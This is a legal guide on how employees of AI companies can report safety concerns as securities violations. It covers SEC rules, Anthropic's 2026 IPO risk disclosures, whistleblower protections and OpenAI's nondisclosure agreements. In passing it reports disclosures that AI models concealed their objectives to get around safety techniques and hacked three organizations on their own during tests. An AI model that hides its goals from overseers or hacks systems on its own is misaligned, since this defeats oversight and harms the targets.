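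In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even where another regulation required disclosure. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert. The Court left open whether silence could violate paragraphs (a) and (c) of the rule, which ban fraudulent schemes and practices. The SEC can also still enforce its disclosure regulations directly.

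Few AI companies say nothing about safety, so an employee should look for an earlier company statement that the undisclosed fact makes misleading. The more general the statement is, the harder it is to show that the omission made it misleading.

### Registration statements

Before an IPO, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1, that describes its business, finances and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, without having to prove intent or recklessness. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Buyers can also sue if the statement omitted facts that SEC regulations require, including the main risks of the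 investment. A company can therefore be liable under Section 11 for silence that is lawful under *Macquarie*.

Companies often warn investors that something "could" happen and "may" harm the business, which is misleading if it has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered that a software bug had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google fixed the bug but did not disclose it, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors' lawsuit to proceed because the earlier warnings presented the danger as purely hypothetical. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

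Facebook warned investors that people could misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. It paid the SEC a $100 million penalty for this in 2019. When investors sued, Facebook argued that its warning was accurate because the misuse had not yet hurt its business. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling stands. Courts elsewhere are less strict. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that risk factors concern the future and that no reasonable investor reads them as a report on the present. The Ninth Circuit's stricter approach helps employees who report companies based in California.

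### Anthropic's Form S-1

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), available on the SEC's website, shows how these rules apply to a frontier AI company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed it on October 26, 2026, and amended it several times, including with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. Trading began two days later. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Section 11 applies to the version that took effect just before the sale, so an employee would need to compare internal evidence with that version, not the October draft.

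The risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are unusually long. They take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the filing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, more than four times that of Meta's.

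ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage on concerns, some from within the company, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". By disclosing that these things have already happened, Anthropic avoids Alphabet and Facebook's mistake of presenting risks that had already materialized as hypothetical.

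According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also admitted that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result". The company noted that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

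Anthropic makes fewer firm promises about safety than warnings about danger. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company accepts outside evaluators working inside it, but will limit the pace of its progress only as part of an industry-wide effort. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as "not hard commitments" and warns that the roadmaps may change, though it promises to grade its progress publicly.

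Anthropic changed one disclosure between drafts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The November 2 amendment added that the company expected it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, a claim specific enough for an insider to check.

The table compares some of these statements with hypothetical internal facts that an employee might discover. None of these facts is an allegation about Anthropic. The last two rows concern documents outside the registration statement, which are subject to Rule 10b-5 but not Section 11. One of these documents is Anthropic's first Risk Report, which includes a section on security controls for its model weights.

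| Anthropic's statement | A fact that would contradict it | A fact that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It has deployed safeguards, which are incomplete and which people have circumvented | Managers had switched off a major safeguard before the offering | A tester finds another way around a safeguard |
| Its ability to measure alignment may decline | The company had already concluded that its main alignment tests no longer worked | Researchers disagree about the result of one test |
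| It may imminently reach the threshold for accelerated progress | It had already determined that it was past the threshold when the shares went on sale | It passed the threshold a month later |
| It will grade its progress toward its roadmap goals | It reported a goal as achieved when it knew otherwise | It missed a goal and said so |
| It uses particular controls to protect model weights | A control that it described as working did not exist | An expert believes that a foreign intelligence service could defeat the controls |

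The table omits the admission about weapons because few test results could contradict it. A company that has told investors its models could meaningfully help someone make a weapon is not hiding that fact if it withholds a new test showing the same thing. An employee could argue that "meaningful assistance" greatly understates the help from a model that guides a novice through every step, and that the difference is material. This is a reasonable argument, but it is about degree, and the company could cite many pages of warnings in reply.

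Incidents that are already public add little to a report. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations on their own during tests, according to an earlier story listed by ABC News. An employee who reported only that event would tell the SEC nothing new, but evidence that Anthropic had misdescribed the event's cause or extent would add new information.

### Do 90 pages of warnings protect the company?

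There is a good case that disclosing risks in an IPO filing helps protect a company from claims that it misled investors. Someone who bought shares after reading that the product might threaten humanity can't easily complain that the company hid the danger. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. Anthropic evidently had lawsuits in mind, since it warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation," as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*.

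Warning investors about future risks does not excuse a company's false statements about the present. A federal judge in New York explained in 1996 that a hiker who knows the Grand Canyon is one foot ahead is not protected by having warned a companion about a ditch. Employees can check specific sentences in a registration statement against internal records, and under Section 11 an error can make the company liable even if it did not intend to deceive. The warnings also help show materiality, because a company that has told investors a safety incident could seriously damage its business will struggle to argue later that investors would not have cared about one.

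The warnings therefore protect Anthropic well against a claim that it concealed the general danger of its technology, but they offer little protection if it misstated a particular fact. Much of what worries safety researchers does not involve a misstatement of that kind. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks the filing considerably plays down the danger and treats alignment as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. Even if he is right, his criticism is about emphasis and judgment, which a court would be unlikely to treat as fraud.

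Full disclosure can also make dangerous conduct lawful under securities law. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 covers deception and manipulation, and that treating shareholders unfairly does not violate it if the company has disclosed the facts. According to Ortutay, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An employee who saw this happen would have a serious concern but, if the disclosure was still accurate, no securities violation to report. Investors may not mind such risks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers AI's potential harm to shareholders but not to everyone else, and proposes a separate public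 risk statement. The objection fairly describes securities law, which protects investors' money and benefits the public only when the two groups' interests coincide.

### SEC cases on exaggerated AI claims

The SEC has brought a series of cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice often called "AI washing". Two investment advisers settled in March 2024. Delphia paid $225,000 for claiming that it used AI to analyze clients' data when it did not, and Global Predictions paid $175,000 for claiming, among other things, to be the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both cases relied mainly on a statute for investment advisers, so they are weak precedents for a case against an AI developer.

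Later cases concerned companies that sold AI products. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, then a listed company, had misled investors about its AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, although most orders needed human help. The company paid no penalty, partly because of its financial condition. In April 2025, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a privately held company with a shopping app, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against him. They alleged that Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did the work by hand.

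In all these cases, the company made its AI sound more capable than it was. A frontier company that hides a dangerous capability makes its model sound less capable, at least in one respect. The legal test is the same, but the SEC's staff would need more technical help. They could ask the people in the Philippines whether they were placing the orders, but to establish that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, they would have to interpret specialized tests on which experts may disagree. An employee who can explain those tests, and show how the company's own experts read them before it made the statement, would be especially valuable.

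Private investors have also sued over AI claims. Apple shareholders sued in June 2025, alleging that the company had overstated how soon new AI features for its Siri assistant would be ready. But as of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a frontier AI company misled investors about the safety of its models. Until one does, the cases about aircraft, mines and data leaks are the best guide.

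### Silent release and false assurance

The silent release is difficult to bring under Rule 10b-5(b), because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that pure silence does not violate it. To report a securities violation, the employee would need one of three other grounds. First, an earlier statement, such as a claim that the company never releases a model with these test results, may have become misleading. Second, if the company was selling shares under a registration statement, Section 11 may have required it to disclose the risk. Third, if executives sold their own shares while they knew of material test results that the buyers did not, they may have broken the rules on insider trading, under which silence can be fraud.

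The false assurance fits these laws well. The company would probably argue that whether a risk is "serious" is a matter of opinion. Under *Omnicare*, that argument fails if the speakers did not believe their own statement, or if they left out test results that investors would have expected them to mention. An email showing that the chief executive saw the results beforehand would help prove intent, and could matter more to the SEC than the results themselves, which may need expert interpretation.

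Materiality can still be disputed. At a company whose value depends on a few frontier models, evidence that the newest one could help cause mass deaths would very likely matter to investors, if only because lawsuits and regulation might follow. A conglomerate could argue that one model hardly affects its earnings. The link to a transaction also depends on whom the company was addressing. If a private company had given the same assurance only in a public blog post, with no sale of shares under way, the case for securities fraud would be much weaker, and consumer-protection law might be the better basis for a report.

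## Protection and awards for reporting to the SEC

Two federal laws protect employees from retaliation for reporting that a company has misled investors. The Dodd-Frank Act covers employees of both private and listed companies, but only if they reported to the SEC before the retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report to a manager, but it applies only to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC, and to their contractors. An employee of a private AI company who tells only a manager about a fraud usually has no protection under either law.

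### Going to the SEC first

Paul Somers, an executive at the data-center company Digital Realty, was dismissed after he told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion (posted by the law firm Goodwin), he was not able to report to the SEC before he lost his job. The Ninth Circuit let him sue under Dodd-Frank anyway, but the Supreme Court reversed 9–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, 2018). The act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission" (U.S. Code), which Somers had not done. The Court rejected a broader reading that would have included people who report only internally (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*, 2018).

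Most employees raise a concern with their manager first. If the manager fires them before they report to the SEC, they have no Dodd-Frank claim over the firing, even if they report afterward. Since 2020, SEC rules have also required the report to be in writing, so a phone call to the agency is not enough.

Even a written report to the SEC may not protect an employee who later complains to a manager. Dodd-Frank protects giving information to the SEC, helping with its investigations, and making disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley or another law under the SEC's jurisdiction protects. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court explained that someone who reports to both the SEC and a manager can win even if the employer knew only about the internal complaint. But that depends on another law protecting the internal complaint, and at a private company Sarbanes-Oxley usually doesn't. Suppose an employee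 of a private AI company sends the SEC an anonymous tip and then complains to a manager, who knows nothing of the tip and fires the employee for complaining. Keeping a tip secret makes retaliation for it less likely, but this employee would struggle to show that the company acted because of the tip. California's Section 1102.5 largely solves this problem because it protects the internal complaint directly.

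### What Sarbanes-Oxley covers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates complaints under the other statute for the Department of Labor, gives its text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The employee must reasonably believe that the reported conduct violates the federal laws on mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, any SEC rule or regulation, or any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The report can go to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. The statute does not list journalists, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) the Ninth Circuit ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

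The phrase "any rule or regulation" is useful because many SEC rules require accurate disclosure, and a company can break them without committing fraud. In 2023, for example, the SEC began requiring listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. An employee in the weak security case who finds that this description is wrong could report a breach of that rule, even if nobody intended to deceive investors. If the company has published no such description, the employee can report only the bad practice itself.

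Sarbanes-Oxley also protects some people who work for private companies. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for privately held firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which were public but had no employees of their own. Lawson had complained about accounting methods that she believed overstated the funds' expenses, and Zang about errors in a draft registration statement. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the act "shelters employees of private contractors and subcontractors" that serve a public company. Without that protection, nobody positioned to notice fraud against the funds' investors could have safely reported it.

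It is unclear how far *Lawson* extends. Morgan Lewis' *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014) notes that the Court mentioned several possible limits, including that the contract should last for a significant period. The government had also suggested that the report should concern the contractor's work for the public company, but the Court did not settle the matter. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal trial court rejected the claim of an employee who said his firm was overbilling a listed drug company, because the alleged fraud was not committed by the listed company against its shareholders.

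OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, a listed company, under a long-term agreement, so OpenAI's employees could argue that their employer is a contractor. The argument would be fairly good for an employee reporting that Microsoft is misleading its own shareholders about a model that OpenAI supplies, but weak for one reporting that OpenAI deceived its own investors.

### When coverage begins, company by company

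Sarbanes-Oxley starts to cover a company when its securities registration takes effect, normally just before its shares begin trading, not when it files a draft. The act defines "issuer" to include a company whose registration statement is still pending, but Congress did not use that word in the anti-retaliation section. A company may also have to register without an IPO once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors. Shares that employees received as pay generally don't count toward those shareholder numbers, so an AI company can have thousands of employee shareholders without being covered by the act.

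| Company | Status in early December 2026 | Does Sarbanes-Oxley apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | Listed for many years | Yes |
| Meta | Listed for many years | Yes |
| xAI | Subsidiary of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Yes, if SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts, as a parent company normally must |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 19, 2026 | Yes |
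| OpenAI | Appears to be still private | Not directly, though *Lawson* may help some employees |

Dodd-Frank applies to all five companies if the employee has reported to the SEC. Courts have generally refused to apply Sarbanes-Oxley's anti-retaliation rule to people who work abroad, so it may not protect Google DeepMind's staff in London.

The change at xAI came after Devin Kim's dismissal. Claims Journal reported that SpaceX was still preparing its IPO when Kim sued months later. Sarbanes-Oxley did not yet apply, and Dodd-Frank did not cover Kim's reports because they were purely internal, which helps explain why the suit relies on California law. An xAI engineer who sent the same warnings today could also invoke Sarbanes-Oxley, but only if the warnings concerned fraud or a breach of an SEC rule.

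Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported the start of trading, which came about three and a half weeks after Anthropic's first public filing. During most of that time, an employee who noticed an error in the registration statement and told only a manager had no direct protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. This gap is unfortunate because a correction is most useful to investors before they buy. The act forbids a listed company to dismiss someone for a report, and it does not expressly require that the company was already listed when the employee made the report. An employee who reported an error in early November and was dismissed in December could therefore argue that the act applies, though the company would answer that the act did not protect the report when the employee made it.

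OpenAI could soon enter the same period. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company had sent the SEC a draft registration statement. It had not decided when to list, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. Employees can check the SEC's public database, EDGAR, to see whether a registration has taken effect. Until one has, they are safest assuming that only a report to the SEC gives them federal protection.

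### Proving retaliation after Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports on mortgage securities reflected his own views. He complained twice to a supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint. A jury awarded him $903,300, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent.

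In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that employees claiming retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley do not have to prove that their employer was hostile. The act divides the burden of proof as California's Section 1102.6 does, so the employee need only show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. Under *Murray*, a manager who admires a safety researcher but drops them from the team because their complaints would be awkward during an IPO has still retaliated.

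Murray still lost his verdict in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), where two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found another fault in the jury instructions. The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. The majority held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. For example, if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower, the report has affected how the company went about the dismissal but has not necessarily helped cause it.

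The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The stricter wording therefore stands in New York, while the Ninth Circuit has used the looser wording in a railroad case under a similar statute. That should help employees in California, although the Second Circuit noted that no court using the looser wording had considered whether it was suitable for a jury. The difference would probably change the outcome only in close cases.

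Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation section does not divide the burden of proof this way. An employee who qualifies under both laws has good reason to use both, because retaliation may be easier to prove under Sarbanes-Oxley and the award of lost pay is larger under Dodd-Frank.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claim starts | Department of Labor, with a much shorter deadline | Federal court |
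| Lost pay | The full amount, with interest | Twice the amount, with interest |
| Return to the job | Yes, with the same seniority | Yes, with the same seniority |
| Other losses | Special damages, which courts have read to include emotional distress | Not listed |
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes |
| Can an employment contract force the claim into private arbitration? | No | Appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia have said yes |

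A researcher who earned $400,000 a year and is out of work for two years could recover $800,000 in back pay under Sarbanes-Oxley or $1.6 million under Dodd-Frank, before interest. If the Department of Labor has not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee can usually take the Sarbanes-Oxley claim to federal court and ask for a jury.

*Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2019) shows why it is worth adding a state claim to federal ones. A jury found that Bio-Rad, a listed laboratory company, fired its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, for telling its audit committee about suspected bribery in China. The Ninth Circuit threw out his Dodd-Frank award because he had not reported to the SEC. It also set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the federal foreign-bribery statute counted as an SEC rule. But it let Wadler keep his damages for dismissal in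 violation of California's public policy.

### Reasonable belief, and dangers that do not concern investors

Both laws use the reasonable-belief standard. The employee must have actually believed that the company was breaking one of the relevant laws, and a reasonable person with the same training and knowledge of the facts could have believed it too. A machine-learning engineer who makes a mistake about securities law is therefore more likely to meet the standard than a lawyer or accountant who makes the same mistake.

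The most helpful decision for AI employees is *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), by the Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board. Two employees of a company that runs drug trials said that colleagues had falsified clinical data. A judge dismissed their complaints because they had not mentioned fraud on shareholders, and the board revived them. It held that under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees do not have to establish every element of fraud, such as materiality, and can report a violation that has not happened yet if they reasonably believe it is likely. Whether Section 1102.5 also covers reports of future violations remains an open question. The board also held that a report of mail or wire fraud need not concern shareholders. On that view, an employee of a listed AI company could report that the company was lying to business customers about safety tests to sell them a model. However, courts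 do not have to follow the board, and some have required a link to shareholders.

In *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014), a claim failed for lack of such a link. Christian Nielsen, a fire-safety engineer, complained that a colleague was approving designs without proper review. The engineering company AECOM dismissed him, and he sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Second Circuit accepted much of the reasoning in *Sylvester* but ruled against him because he had not plausibly explained how the poor reviews would amount to a fraud on shareholders. The courts did not have to decide whether he was right to worry about people dying in fires.

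The employee in the silent release is in much the same position. Even if they sincerely believe that the model could help someone cause mass deaths, neither federal law will protect them unless they also reasonably believe that the company violated securities law or one of the other laws that Sarbanes-Oxley lists. Reporting to the SEC does not remove this obstacle, because the SEC's rules for Dodd-Frank protection also require a reasonable belief in a possible securities violation. Without that belief, the employee would have to rely on state law. An employee in the false assurance case can point to what the company told investors and only needs to explain why the test results made it misleading.

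Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists safety concerns of interest to any federal agency among the potential violations that AI employees can report to the SEC. Employees can send the SEC such concerns, but the law may not protect them if there is no securities violation. Two other whistleblower lawyers are more cautious in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), writing that employees of listed companies with AI products "may be protected" by Sarbanes-Oxley if the report implicates securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of an SEC rule.

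### Frances Haugen's reports about Facebook

No general law prohibited the harms that worried Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, and many AI employees would have the same problem. She copied thousands of pages of internal research and left the company in 2021. Her lawyers, from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, then filed at least eight complaints with the SEC.

The complaints compared Facebook's public statements with its own research. For example, the company regularly announced that its systems found more than 90 percent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. An internal document estimated that it acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures could be accurate, because the first covers only posts that Facebook removed. Haugen argued that investors who heard only the first figure would be misled about how well the company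 controlled the problem, and that advertisers and users might leave if they knew the truth.

An employee of an AI company could likewise compare a published safety report with the unpublished test results behind it. The comparison is most convincing when both documents concern the same model and risk, and the employee can show who had read the internal one. A sentence or two on how the danger could cost investors money also helps.

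Haugen's disclosures had large effects, but mostly outside securities law. She testified in the Senate in October 2021, and later that month Facebook told investors that it faced government investigations and requests about a former employee's allegations. No SEC enforcement action against the company over her complaints is publicly known. In October 2023, more than 40 states sued the company, by then called Meta, over harm to young users, relying mainly on consumer-protection law. Framing a safety concern as a securities issue can bring it under a law that protects the employee who reports it and get it before officials, but it doesn't make the SEC the agency most likely to act.

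Haugen's case also did not fully test the protection, because she had already left Facebook and no court had to decide whether the company could have fired her. She gave documents to *The Wall Street Journal* as well, and neither federal law protects that disclosure, so not everything she did is a safe model for an employee who wants to keep the job.

### Filing a tip

Under the SEC's 2011 rules, a whistleblower submits a tip through the agency's website or on a paper form called Form TCR (for "tip, complaint or referral"). The form has questions about who broke the law, what happened and when, how the person knows, and what documents support the account. Anyone who wants an award must also declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge.

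An employee who wants to report anonymously and remain eligible for an award needs a lawyer. The lawyer checks the employee's identity, keeps a signed copy of the form, and sends the SEC a version without the name. SEC staff then send their questions to the lawyer. The employee must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays an award, but not to the company or the public.

The SEC must also protect the identity of people who give their names. It may disclose information that could identify them if a public case requires it, and it may share their information with the Justice Department and certain other regulators, which must normally keep it confidential too. However, if only five people at an AI company saw a test result, the company may be able to work out roughly who reported it from the SEC's first questions.

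The statute behind the SEC's program refers to any violation of the securities laws. It does not require a private company to have filed a Form D, the notice that many companies send the SEC after selling shares privately. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto suggest that the program may cover a private company if it has filed one, and the form is useful evidence that a sale took place. Employees can send a tip even if their contract forbids them to contact the SEC, because SEC Rule 21F-17 bans such restrictions.

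### Awards

The SEC pays an award if someone voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The information can come from the person's own analysis or direct knowledge, so a researcher who uses scattered test results to work out that a public claim is false can qualify. Information taken only from news reports does not count. The law also bars awards to people convicted of a related crime, and SEC rules limit when directors, officers and compliance staff can receive awards, which could affect some people who oversee safety policies.

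The award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects, which may be less than the sanctions it imposed. If the SEC orders an AI company to pay $20 million and collects $15 million, the award is between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. Under a 2020 rule, the SEC normally pays the full 30 percent when that comes to $5 million or less, so the employee could expect $4.5 million. Two employees who both contributed would share that amount. The SEC pays awards from a fund that it finances with penalties.

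Total payments vary greatly from year to year. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, the SEC awarded almost $600 million, including a record $279 million to one person. The next year it awarded about $255 million to 47 people and received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Even excluding those two people's tips, very few tips lead to an award.

In February 2025, the SEC created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies whose work includes fraud involving AI. In March, it withdrew its enforcement director's power to open formal investigations, so staff needed the commissioners' approval before they could issue subpoenas. The new unit may help technical tips reach staff who understand them, but the approval rule could slow investigations of companies that refuse to cooperate.

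The SEC's settlements with Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto over exaggerated AI claims were all below the $1 million threshold for an award. A case against a frontier company could be far larger. If Facebook's $100 million penalty over user data had resulted from an employee's tip, the award would have been between $10 million and $30 million.

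## Secrecy agreements and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI

An employee with a good legal basis for a report may still have signed a contract that appears to forbid it. Staff at technology companies usually sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) when they join, which bars them from sharing confidential information. Some also sign a non-disparagement agreement when they leave, which bars them from criticizing the company even if they use only public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers on public policy grounds. But the employee cannot be sure of that in advance, and LawAI considers an NDA a powerful deterrent even when a court might not enforce it.

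### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox described the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back past pay, whereas an ordinary severance agreement offers extra money in return for silence.

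In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to decide whether to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the right-to-warn letter, refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized within a day or so. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that Altman had signed corporate documents that included the power to cancel equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units"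 and released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements.

OpenAI gave way within six days of the first story, and no court or regulator had ordered it to.

### The complaint and OpenAI's replies

After OpenAI backed down, it was still unclear whether its old agreements had been illegal. By July 1, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC, and their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the agency's chair asking for an investigation. The letter became public on July 13. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), Kohn wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for each improper contract, and require it to tell past and current employees about their right to report. The firm has kept the complaint itself confidential, so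 outsiders know the disputed clauses mainly from Kohn's descriptions and Vox's reporting.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on August 1. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Any such request would suggest that employees thought they needed permission. Grassley set a deadline of August 15.

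OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency. Bourgeois added that OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents. Grassley's staff had been requesting those documents since July without receiving them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reported on a letter to five other senators in which OpenAI said it might still enforce non-disparagement agreements if they were mutual, meaning that the company and the employee had each promised not to criticize the other.

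The OpenAI replies quoted in newspapers focused on criticism and equity. Kohn also alleged that employees had to give up any SEC award, which the quoted replies did not address.

### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted in 2011 to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA against such a communication breaks the rule. The SEC makes an exception for some information that lawyers learn while representing a client, so the rule helps a company's in-house lawyers less than its engineers.

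According to *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), a guide by SEC staff, a company can break the rule even if it doesn't stop anyone from reporting. Codes of conduct and training materials can violate the rule, as can contracts. The rule also applies outside employment, and the SEC has used it against a company that would return investors' money only if they promised not to report the company. This matters for outside evaluators, whom most whistleblower laws do not cover. A developer would break the rule if its contract with a testing organization barred the organization's staff from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation.

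Only the SEC can bring a case under Rule 21F-17(a). An employee who has signed an illegal clause can send the SEC a copy but cannot sue the company for using it. If the company sued the employee for talking to the SEC, the employee could cite the rule to ask the court not to enforce the clause.

### The four alleged defects

Kohn alleged four defects in OpenAI's agreements and cited earlier SEC cases for each. The table shows the closest precedents, including some that Kohn did not cite. The company settled in each of these cases.

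| Alleged defect | SEC case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC | NeuStar (2016) | $180,000 |
| Employees needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | KBR (2015) | $130,000 |
| | Brink's (2022) | $400,000 |
| Employees had to keep the agreement itself secret | J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) | $18 million |
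| Employees gave up any whistleblower award | BlueLinx (2016) | $265,000 |
| | Monolith Resources (2023) | $225,000 |
| | Foot Locker (2026) | $148,000 |

**Non-disparagement.** A report of fraud is bound to disparage the company, so a promise never to disparage it covers the report unless the contract makes an exception. Kohn cited the SEC's case against Brink's, a cash-transport company, but the order describes confidentiality clauses, not a ban on criticism. The case against NeuStar, a technology company, is a better precedent. NeuStar's severance agreements forbade any communication with the SEC that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company, and this impeded at least one former employee, according to the SEC's *Company Violated Rule Aimed at Protecting Potential Whistleblowers* (2016). Anyone who broke the clause risked losing all but $100 of their severance pay.

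NeuStar's clause mentioned the SEC, while OpenAI's allegedly just failed to exempt it. OpenAI would probably have failed if it had argued that a general promise not to criticize a company does not stop anyone from contacting a regulator. In the KBR case, the SEC found a violation even though the clause was a general ban on discussing an interview without permission and did not mention the agency.

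KBR, an engineering company, made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement that they could be fired for discussing the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) penalized KBR in its first case about restrictive language under the rule, even though it knew of no instance in which the company had prevented an employee from contacting the agency.

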